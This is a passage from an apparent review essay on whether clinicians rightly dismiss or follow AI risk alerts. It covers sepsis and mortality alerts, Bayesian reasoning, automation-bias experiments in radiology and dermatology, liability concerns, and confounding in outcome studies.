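Clinicians can also know things that a model doesn't take into account. Scientific American reported the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure had just arrived when his hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

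Hart's objection was sound, but it was to the treatment rather than the warning. The dialysis catheter he saw meant that fluids were more dangerous, but it also made sepsis more likely, because it gives bacteria a route into the blood. The model's data may even have included her kidney disease. The mistake was in the protocol, which turned every flag into the same order. This account comes mainly from Hart, and the hospital declined to comment on the case.

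Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley quoted in the same article, says more broadly that much of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions, never enters the record. Nurses and physicians in studies reviewed by *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* also saw bedside cues and intuition as their advantage over alerts. They valued predictions more when the data were unclear and they were unsure what to do.

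*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) tested whether this confidence is justified. At an American emergency department, 59 senior physicians rated critically ill patients' likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100, fifteen minutes after the patients arrived. Over 2,484 encounters, their ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data available at that point and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard screening scores.

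The comparison is somewhat biased towards the physicians. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if it was recorded in the discharge diagnosis, and doctors who suspect sepsis early may be more likely to record it later. These physicians were also attending to a critically ill patient in front of them, whereas a ward doctor may receive an alert about someone they last saw in the morning. Even a physician who is more accurate than a model can benefit from using it if the two make different mistakes.

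### How far an alert should change a doctor's mind

Even a doctor who takes an alert seriously may be right to remain unconvinced. Bayes' theorem shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

Odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

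Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98 (about 0.02). The alert in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives about 0.16, a probability of 14%, as in that example. The doctor should be more worried than before, but is still right to think the patient probably doesn't have sepsis.

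This calculation treats the alert as entirely new evidence. Suppose instead that the doctor settled on 2% after considering the patient's fast pulse, and that the same pulse is the main reason the model fired the alert. The relevant likelihood ratio is then the one for patients with a fast pulse. If the alert fires for 80% of those who have sepsis and 40% of those who don't, that ratio is 2. The table applies both ratios to 1,000 patients whose risk is 2%.

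| | Alert is new evidence | Alert mostly repeats known signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | 98 | 392 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of sepsis after an alert | 14% | 4% |

A doctor in the second situation who moved from 2% to 14% would be counting the fast pulse twice.

The same thing happens with real tools. The figures from Kamran and colleagues imply likelihood ratios of about 3.7, 1.7 and 1.0 at their three stages. The original Epic alert therefore had essentially no predictive value once they removed everything that followed clinicians' own suspicions. For the second version, the results of Wong and colleagues imply ratios from about 3.5 at Michigan to 15 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

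The tool in the survey by Ginestra and colleagues had a likelihood ratio of 13 when its developers validated it, enough to raise a 2% risk to 21%. Yet most prescribers said the alert had not changed their estimate. They may have been right, because validation measures how well an alert separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, not how much it adds to what prescribers already know. Or they may have ignored good evidence. To find out, researchers would have to record each prescriber's estimate before the alert appears and then see which patients develop sepsis, which none of these studies did.

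### When the first estimate is wrong

People who blame dismissal on a poor fit with the doctor's expectations can reply, with good reason, that the calculation starts from the doctor's own estimate, which a wrong frame would distort. The experienced doctor in the hip-replacement case put the patient's pulse of 102 down to pain and never looked at her drug chart. She takes a beta-blocker, so that reading is more worrying than in most patients. If a doctor who had considered this put her risk at 10%, an alert with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise it to 47%, and even a ratio of 2 would raise it to 18%.

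A wrong mental model can also make an alert seem more redundant than it is. If a doctor has attributed an abnormal pulse to pain, an alert based on that pulse appears to add nothing. But if the explanation is wrong, the doctor needs to reconsider the pulse.

Doctors' first estimates are probably least reliable when sepsis looks unusual. In *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients*, Wallgren, Antonsson and colleagues (2016) found that emergency patients with sepsis whose main complaint was a general decline waited longer for antibiotics and died more often than those with other complaints. They may also have been frailer, so the delay doesn't necessarily explain why more of them died.

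A low probability doesn't settle what to do, either. A doctor who measures lactate in every flagged patient will test about seven people for each one with sepsis if the probability is 14%, and 25 if it is 4%. Both may be worthwhile when the test is cheap and the disease can kill within days, but giving all of those patients antibiotics at once is harder to justify. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* analysed 34,087 patients with suspected sepsis. About 40% had only possible sepsis, and very few of them went on to develop it. The timing of antibiotics made little difference to outcomes in this group. A 4% risk is therefore a better reason to withhold antibiotics than to skip examining the patient.

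Even quick checks take up staff time when there are many of them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that his hospital requires staff to assess every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, and says the checks take nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

### Fear of being sued

Doctors also think about how a decision would look in court, which can make them more or less likely to act on an alert. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, explain that doctors who expect blame for ignoring AI may hesitate to use their own judgement, while those who expect to be held responsible whatever happens may disregard the AI altogether.

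The two researchers interviewed ten physicians, most of them still in training, about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. Most said they would disregard a recommendation that conflicted with their own plan, because following it might expose them to additional liability. All ten worried that physicians would rely on the system without thinking, which could amount to negligence. But rejecting a recommendation also leaves a record, and one physician imagined a lawyer asking which guidelines had justified the rejection and how well the physician knew them. The British GPs in the study by Burns and colleagues had similar fears and felt obliged to act on scores they didn't believe.

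Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the fear of overriding AI has some basis. In the case described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an AI system correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Among 282 participants, when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

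Knowing how often the tool errs can also affect the verdict. In an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants, half sided against a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

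Neither experiment involved a sepsis alert, and jurors may judge a risk score differently from a mark on a scan. If they judge both the same way, a doctor who disagrees with an alert would be legally safest examining the patient again and recording why sepsis seemed unlikely.

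## Whether experience makes doctors more likely to dismiss AI output

Researchers often claim that experienced doctors dismiss AI output regardless of its quality, while novices follow it even when it is wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, describes experts as discounting even superior recommendations and novices as following poor ones without enough scrutiny. If this is true of risk alerts, senior doctors will ignore correct alerts and junior doctors will act on false ones.

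To find out whether experts dismiss AI advice too often, researchers must give them correct advice that contradicts their own opinion. Most experiments have concentrated on wrong advice, which is needed to test whether novices dismiss too little. "Experience" can also mean years in practice, expertise in the task, or familiarity with the tool, and a doctor may have one without the others. For example, a surgeon with 25 years in practice may never have learned to read a mammogram.

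### Eighty physicians and a lung scan

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) is a common source for the claim. It reports an experiment with 68 novices, who were medical students or doctors in their first clinical year, and 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. Each participant looked at CT scans of three patients and decided whether each had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), thinking aloud as they worked. For the first patient they had only the scan. For the other two they also had a table of lung measurements and a one-line AI recommendation, "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers had made up both recommendations, one correct and one wrong, and showed them in random order. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so participants could in principle catch the error.

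The main experiment had 47 novices. Without advice, 77% were right, compared with 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The wrong-advice trial excluded three novices who had not noticed the recommendation, even though it was one of only three things on the screen. Of the remaining 44, 36 began with the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer.

From the recordings, Jussupow and colleagues identified five patterns of decision-making.

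| Pattern | What the physician does | When it produces an error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Finds that the AI agrees with an opinion based on the data, or bases the opinion on the AI's answer from the start | The shared answer is wrong |
| Belief conformity | Settles a disagreement by general trust, either ignoring the AI or favouring it, without rechecking the data | The more trusted side is wrong |
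| Self-justification | Rechecks only the data behind the original opinion | The original opinion is wrong |
| System-justification | Looks for data that support the AI's answer, or for a fault that would explain it away | The AI is wrong and the physician supports it, or it is right and the physician explains it away |
| Active consideration | Checks both the original opinion and the AI's answer against all the data | Seldom |

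Novices often favoured the AI. One participant correctly diagnosed COPD, then saw that the tool disagreed. She reasoned that she was not an expert in the disease, said she would want to ask one, and changed her answer without looking at the scan again. Another saw signs of COPD but sided with the AI by choosing emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD. This let him say that the patient was ill without contradicting the tool, but the answer was wrong.

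A third participant explained away the AI's answer by deciding that one lung density value had caused the AI's error, though nothing was wrong with the value. The advice she rejected was wrong, but her faulty reasoning could also have led her to reject correct advice. By contrast, a participant who used active consideration deliberately formed her opinion before reading the recommendation. She then went through the scan again from top to bottom, asked whether its fairly mild changes could belong to a healthy patient, and kept her correct diagnosis.

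### Monitoring oneself and monitoring the system

Jussupow and colleagues explain the patterns by metacognition, or keeping track of one's own thinking. This includes judging how well one's own reasoning is going (self-monitoring) and how well the AI is doing (system-monitoring). Both can be superficial, as when a physician thinks "I'm no expert" or "it has learned from thousands of scans", or specific, as when a physician asks which measurement led to a particular conclusion.

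When the AI disagrees, physicians first compare their general confidence in themselves and in the system. If one is much stronger, they decide immediately, a response called belief conformity. If the two are about equal, they return to the data. Active consideration requires them to monitor both themselves and the system. Those who monitor only themselves tend to repeat their original reasoning, and those who monitor only the system look for evidence about the AI's answer and stop questioning their own.

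A physician's confidence was a poor indicator of how they had treated the AI's output. Physicians who explained it away were about as confident as those who had weighed all the information, while those who favoured the AI were the least confident.

Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) gave reasons that fit this account. Some changed their rating of a mammogram because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI.

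### What the radiologists did differently

Some novices based their opinion on the AI's answer from the start, but none of the 12 radiologists did. The radiologists were also more likely to ignore advice that contradicted them, even when it was correct. This is the evidence for the common claim that experience makes doctors more likely to dismiss AI output, but the groups differed much less in accuracy than in reasoning.

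| Group | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without clinical experience | 81% | 87% | 46% |
| Novices with 6 to 12 months' experience | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% |

None of the differences between the radiologists and the novices was statistically significant. Wrong advice still misled some radiologists, often because they looked for a diagnosis that would fit both their own findings and the AI's answer. The idea that experts wrongly reject good advice has even less support here, because only two of the 12 radiologists gave a wrong answer when the advice was correct.

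The timing of the AI's recommendation may also have mattered. Eight of the 12 radiologists saw it only after the scan and the measurements, while the novices in the main experiment saw everything at once. When Jussupow and colleagues gave the delayed version to 21 other novices, these novices also ignored the AI much more often. Some of the experts' apparent stubbornness could therefore come from having made up their minds before they saw the recommendation.

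Nor was it foolish to follow the AI. Jussupow and colleagues had told participants that it was right 90% of the time. Suppose a novice who is right 77% of the time disagrees with such a tool on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are unrelated:

Chance that the tool is right = (0.90 × 0.23) ÷ (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) = 73%

For a radiologist who is right 83% of the time, the figure is still about 64%. A participant who saw nothing decisive in the scan had good reason to defer, even though the tool was wrong half the time. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that if the tool had been as accurate as they claimed, the novices would have scored about 87% with it, ten points higher than without it.

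### Junior doctors and wrong advice

The evidence that novices follow wrong advice is stronger. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast imaging cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation. Each case described the patient and the imaging findings in words, then gave the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. There were two versions of each case, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by at least 33 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version. The table shows how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

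| | Early-stage, right estimate | Early-stage, wrong estimate | Advanced, right estimate | Advanced, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 77% | 45% | 91% | 89% |
| Malignant | 92% | 48% | 88% | 96% |
| Benign | 76% | 48% | 92% | 92% |

When the AI's risk estimate for a cancer was too low, early-stage residents' accuracy fell by almost half. Their median confidence in the AI was 3 out of 5 for these cases, compared with 4 when it was right, but they often followed it anyway. Advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 when the AI was right to 1 in these cases.

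These results come from a small sample. Each percentage for the malignant and benign cases represents about 25 answers, so the advanced residents' apparent improvement from 88% to 96% is a difference of two answers. The residents also always had an AI estimate, so the study can't show how much the correct estimates helped. Every advanced resident had completed the breast rotation, so the effects of seniority and training in the task can't be separated.

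Dusunceli Atman and colleagues offer two explanations for the advanced residents' steadiness. The residents may have looked at a case more carefully when a number contradicted their impression, or they may simply have dismissed the number. The researchers recorded the residents' answers but not their reasoning, so they can't tell which explanation is right. This matters for risk alerts because residents who simply dismiss conflicting numbers would also dismiss correct ones.

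Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test whether fluent explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. Their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. In the experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for an average of six years, had the harder task of naming the disease in 12 photographs, as did 320 medical students. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

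When the AI was right, the written explanation raised the public's accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 9 for the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 15 for the diagnosis alone. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence.

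The results may overstate how well the physicians resisted wrong AI advice. Without AI, they put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues also counted participants as deferential if they were right on some images when the AI was right and on none when it was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI but recognised few skin diseases could meet that definition, so the students may have seemed more deferential just because they knew less dermatology.

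The physicians' resistance also depended on when the advice appeared. The share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis and a written explanation before giving their own answer than when they answered first. Jussupow and colleagues also found that participants ignored the AI more often when its advice came late. Research on illness scripts suggests that experienced doctors can often reach a working diagnosis from a few early cues, so an alert may be more likely to reach them after they have decided. If so, they might dismiss more alerts than junior colleagues even if they don't object to AI more strongly.

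### Very experienced readers who were misled

Experience gave much less protection in a study of real mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

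| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists did better than the others when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. Experts who dismissed all AI suggestions would have scored about the same whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Experience made the most difference when the AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either other group to follow the AI in giving too high a rating.

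The Turkish residents may have responded differently because their cases described the findings in words and the wrong estimates were far off. A trained reader could see that a description of a typical cancer did not fit a low risk estimate. Rating actual images leaves more room for doubt, and a suggested rating can lead an unsure reader to the wrong answer.

A study of brain scans produced results closer to those of the Turkish study. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine readers with a commercial tool that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. At places where the tool had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers were certain that there was none in 63% of their ratings when they worked without the tool, but in only 23% when they used it. For very experienced readers, the figure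 was 63% both times. Inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool, finding all the real aneurysms with it and only 69% without it. However, each group had just three readers.

The same doctors can also dismiss one kind of AI error and accept another. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which ten mammogram readers looked at 60 cases with and without a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same kind of case unaided, and they looked at the images slightly less. When the tool marked healthy tissue, their specificity was higher than without it, at 39% compared with 21%. This suggests that a doctor who freely dismisses false alerts may still be reassured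 when no alert appears, though the study did not compare levels of experience.

### Years in practice, expertise in the task and familiarity with the tool

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors with different levels of expertise in reading chest X-rays. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read these images but have less training in it. Each doctor received diagnostic advice on eight cases, and the advice was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI.

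Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much as advice they thought came from a human. This suggests that people may think experts dismiss AI because experts criticize it more than novices do, even though they may rely on it to a similar degree. Expertise in the task did help radiologists resist wrong advice. In this study, 28% of radiologists were wrong every time the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of radiologists were never misled, compared with 17% of the other physicians. Radiologists with more years of experience were also more accurate overall, but years of experience did not predict who would be misled within either group.

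A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), used only correct advice and found no significant effect of years in practice on accuracy. Marking the relevant area of the X-ray improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by about six percentage points. The radiologists' gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

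The largest study of the question found that radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict, separately or together, who would benefit from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Some improved with AI and others got worse. The AI's accuracy mattered more than their experience, and they did worse when its errors were larger.

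Yu and colleagues also found no reliable evidence for the popular idea that weaker radiologists gain most from AI. They show that researchers can easily find this pattern by mistake because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to misread several X-rays without AI will probably do better on the same X-rays the second time, even if the AI contributes nothing. To avoid this error, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between lower skill and greater benefit.

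By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, although many had only one reader at a given level of experience. Yu and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out the common claim that experience makes doctors more likely to dismiss AI output, because they measured how much radiologists benefited from the AI, not how much they relied on it. A radiologist who ignores the AI would show no benefit, and so might one who always follows it, if its errors reduce their accuracy as much as its correct predictions improve it.

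Familiarity with the tool is the least studied of the three. Yu and colleagues asked whether radiologists had used AI tools at all, not whether they knew how often a particular tool was wrong. In the experiments by Dratsch and Kim, readers first saw the tool get every example right, on ten mammograms in Dratsch's and five brain scans in Kim's. Ward doctors, by contrast, usually see several false sepsis alerts for each true one. The best evidence from practice is the TREWS data, in which clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were less likely to dismiss a correct one.

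### From images to warnings

In almost all these experiments, doctors interpreted an image or a written case with advice about what was already wrong, whereas a risk alert predicts something that may not have happened yet. Even an experiment about sepsis, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), gave its 228 physicians advice on how to treat a patient rather than a warning about who would become ill.

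The difference limits the results in three ways. First, an expert can check advice about a scan against the scan, but an early warning may come before there is anything to check it against. A doctor who is good at recognising sepsis may then be especially sure that the patient doesn't have it. Senior doctors could therefore be more likely to dismiss a correct warning because of the same skill that protected advanced residents from wrong estimates.

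Second, most of the AI advice in the experiments was correct, whereas most sepsis alerts are false. Novices who defer to a tool they believe is right nine times out of ten may not defer to one that is usually wrong. Third, participants had agreed to consider the advice and had to give an answer, whereas a doctor on a ward can close an alert in the middle of another task.

Interviews about hospital alerts suggest that inexperienced doctors also dismiss warnings, some because they lack the knowledge to do anything else with them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, which was not specifically about AI, many participants believed that senior clinicians suffered more from alert fatigue. But participants who were more senior said that they felt it less than when they were junior, because they now had the confidence to respond appropriately with less effort.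 One recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior "without really understanding the reason why". *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a 2026 study at an American health system, found that many trainees considered sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

In *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts*, staff at English hospitals generally found sepsis alerts less useful as they gained training and experience, though some senior staff valued them as reminders about patients far down a long list. Junior staff said that an alert gave them more confidence to investigate and to call a senior colleague. Even when a junior doctor acts on an alert this way, the senior doctor who answers the call may still dismiss it.

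## Whether dismissed alerts should have been acted on

A doctor should have acted on a dismissed alert if the patient was in danger and acting would have helped. Most studies can only check whether the patient was in danger. They compare how often patients died or developed the predicted illness when their doctors agreed with an alert and when they didn't. But doctors don't agree with alerts at random, so the two groups differ before anyone acts. A few trials avoid this problem by assigning alerts at random, but their results conflict.

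### Doctors who disagreed with a mortality alert

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, 2026) studied doctors' answers when they were prompted to say whether they agreed with an alert. A deep-learning model flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying, to prompt a goals-of-care discussion, in which a doctor asks a seriously ill patient what treatment they would want. Between December 2020 and December 2024, hospital physicians recorded an opinion on 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

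Doctors disagreed more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, and for certain diagnoses such as COVID-19. These could be good reasons to expect a patient to survive, or the patient may not have matched the doctor's idea of someone near death. If the model already accounted for age and severity, a doctor who lowered the risk estimate because of them would be counting them twice.

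Saleska and colleagues then tested whether the doctors' opinions improved the prediction of death within 30 days. The alert fired at a score of 25%. To narrow down the flagged patients, they tried keeping only those whose doctor agreed with the alert, or only those with a score of at least 50%. Both methods had an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57, slightly better than guessing. For a yes-or-no judgement, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so doctors who agreed with the alert for 92% of the patients who died and 80% of those who survived would score 0.56. Using the doctors' agreement caught more of the patients who died, while the 50% threshold classified more patients correctly overall.

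These low scores measure how well doctors and the model ranked patients who all already had a high risk score. That is harder than telling very ill patients from fairly healthy ones, so the low scores don't mean that doctors or the model are poor at predicting death in general.

The result does not show that dismissing alerts was usually right or usually wrong. Patients whose doctors disagreed did not survive much more often than the rest, as would be expected if the disagreement were usually sound, and the model's stricter threshold did not clearly outperform the doctors, so the disagreement does not appear to have usually been a mistake either.

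Agreement with the alert made a bigger difference to what happened next. Doctors who agreed were far more likely to document a goals-of-care discussion, refer the patient to palliative care or change the patient's code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation. Saleska and colleagues conclude that agreement was critical for prompting these actions. But a doctor who was already planning the discussion would be likely to agree anyway, so agreement may not have caused the action. To reduce this problem, the researchers used inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to patients whose doctor's answer was unusual for someone with their recorded characteristics. This can balance the groups for age and diagnosis, but not for anything missing from the data, such as a family having asked for a meeting the day before.

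The discussions may also have affected the test of the doctors' judgement. A patient who talks about their goals may decline intensive care and die sooner, in line with their wishes. The death would then count as evidence that the doctor was right to agree with the alert, even though agreeing had affected when the patient died.

Death within 30 days is also an imperfect test of whether an end-of-life discussion was worthwhile, since a patient with a 30% risk of dying who survives may still be glad to have had one. Some doctors may have disagreed with the alert because they didn't want to start the discussion. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, note that clinicians may find these conversations uncomfortable and often lack training in them.

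### A model that outperformed the physicians

The case against dismissal would be stronger if the model clearly predicted better than the doctors. Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022), in *When Performance is not Enough*, found that a model did so in a test with the records of 120 kidney transplant patients, who often get infections because they take drugs that suppress the immune system. Four senior and four junior physicians estimated each patient's chance of a serious infection within 90 days, with up to half an hour per patient. In the second part of the test, they also saw a dashboard with the model's risk score over time, a traffic-light rating and the features that had most influenced the prediction.

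| AUROC | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Senior physicians | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| All physicians | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The model alone scored 0.72, so physicians who had copied its score would have done better than either group. With the dashboard, physicians also predicted infection less often. They caught 37% of infections instead of 45%, but wrongly predicted an infection in 17% of patients without one instead of 31%.

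The seniors' decline is difficult to interpret, because their accuracy should have stayed about the same if they had ignored the model. But each figure for the juniors and seniors comes from only 60 estimates by four people, so the changes could be due to chance. The comparison with the model may not be quite fair either, because its published sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply a group in which about 12% developed an infection, compared with 32% of the physicians' cases.

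Roller and colleagues also found that the model identified some at-risk patients whom the physicians missed, and they see this as a reason to use the model as a double check. But the test used past records, so the physicians' decisions could not help or harm any patient.

### Confirmed and dismissed sepsis alerts

The largest set of clinicians' responses to alerts on real wards comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool. The adoption study at five hospitals reported how many alerts clinicians confirmed, and the figures for the rest come from subtraction.

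| Clinician's response | Alerts | Patient met the researchers' definition of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 10,644 | 5,388 (51%) |
| Dismissed | 17,599 | 2,215 (13%) |
| Never evaluated | 3,348 | 430 (13%) |

By this measure, about seven in eight dismissals were correct. But clinicians also dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated in patients who did have sepsis. Clinicians may have been less accurate than both figures suggest, because a patient whose doctor dismisses the alert and orders no tests is less likely to count as having had sepsis.

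For septic patients in the TREWS study who had not yet received antibiotics, clinicians were 28% more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient had no more than one of three common signs: a raised lactate, an abnormal temperature and an abnormal white blood cell count. They were 31% less likely to dismiss it if the patient was over 70. Emergency clinicians dismissed these alerts about half as often as other clinicians, and clinicians with recent experience of TREWS dismissed them about a third less often than those without.

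Clinicians were 46% more likely to dismiss a correct sepsis alert if the patient was sicker than most, the opposite of severity's effect in the mortality study. The researchers suggest that other serious conditions can hide the signs of sepsis. A doctor who has already attributed low blood pressure to a heart attack may see no need for a second explanation.

Clinicians also dismissed about 20% more of these correct alerts on evening and night shifts, even after the researchers accounted for differences between the patients. The time of day is no reason to doubt that a patient has sepsis, so workload rather than clinical judgement probably led to some of these dismissals.

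Adams and colleagues (2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison group included both dismissed alerts and alerts that nobody had evaluated in time, so the study didn't measure the effect of dismissal alone.

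The more serious difficulty is confounding, where something that influences the doctor's response also influences the outcome. Suppose one patient has a fever, shivering and an obvious urinary infection. Another has heart failure and low blood pressure that could come from either the heart or an infection. A doctor will probably confirm the first alert quickly and hesitate over the second. The first patient is also more likely to survive, regardless of how the doctor responds to the alert, because the illness is simpler and easier to treat. Researchers can adjust for recorded diagnoses and severity, but not for everything that made one case clearer than the other.

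The size of the difference also suggests confounding. In the adoption study, clinicians ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner for patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, the figure cited by Dutta and colleagues, earlier antibiotics would explain a reduction of about 7%, not 19%. Faster fluids or closer monitoring might explain some of the rest. Prompt confirmation may not even have caused the earlier orders, since a doctor who already believes that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics.

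### A specialist's advice that most teams declined

In a trial of clot prevention in children, following the advice looked harmful because of confounding. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports the CLOT trial, which covered 17,427 admissions to a children's hospital in Nashville. A model calculated each child's risk of a blood clot every day. In the half of admissions randomly assigned to the intervention, a haematologist reviewed the records of children whose risk reached 2.5%. If a preventive blood thinner seemed suitable, the haematologist spoke to the child's medical team and discussed the risk factors if asked, but the team never saw the model's score.

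The haematologists recommended treatment in 287 cases, and the teams started it in 74 (26%). When they did not start it, teams explained that the child was about to go home, that a central line (a tube in a large vein, which can cause clots) would probably come out within a day, or that another specialist had declined the recommendation. Several also worried about bleeding.

These refusals are hard to attribute to an unexplained prediction, because a human expert had already removed the unsuitable cases and gave the teams the advice. Some of the teams' reasons were sensible, since a child's risk falls once the line comes out. Walker and colleagues think the fear of bleeding was exaggerated. They cite earlier research and point out that none of the 74 treated children had a major bleed, although three had minor ones. On its own, finding no major bleeds in 74 children is still compatible with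 a true rate of up to about 4%.

| High-risk admissions | Number | Developed a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 932 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Team declined the advice | 213 | 9 (4.2%) |
| Team followed the advice | 74 | 7 (9.5%) |

These figures are more likely to mean that teams accepted treatment for the children they were most worried about than that blood thinners cause clots. The model's median peak risk was 9.0% for children whose teams followed the advice and 7.9% for those whose teams declined it. After adjustment for predicted risk, there was no clear difference between the groups. The unadjusted figures therefore don't establish that doctors should decline such advice, just as the TREWS comparison doesn't establish that they should confirm alerts quickly.

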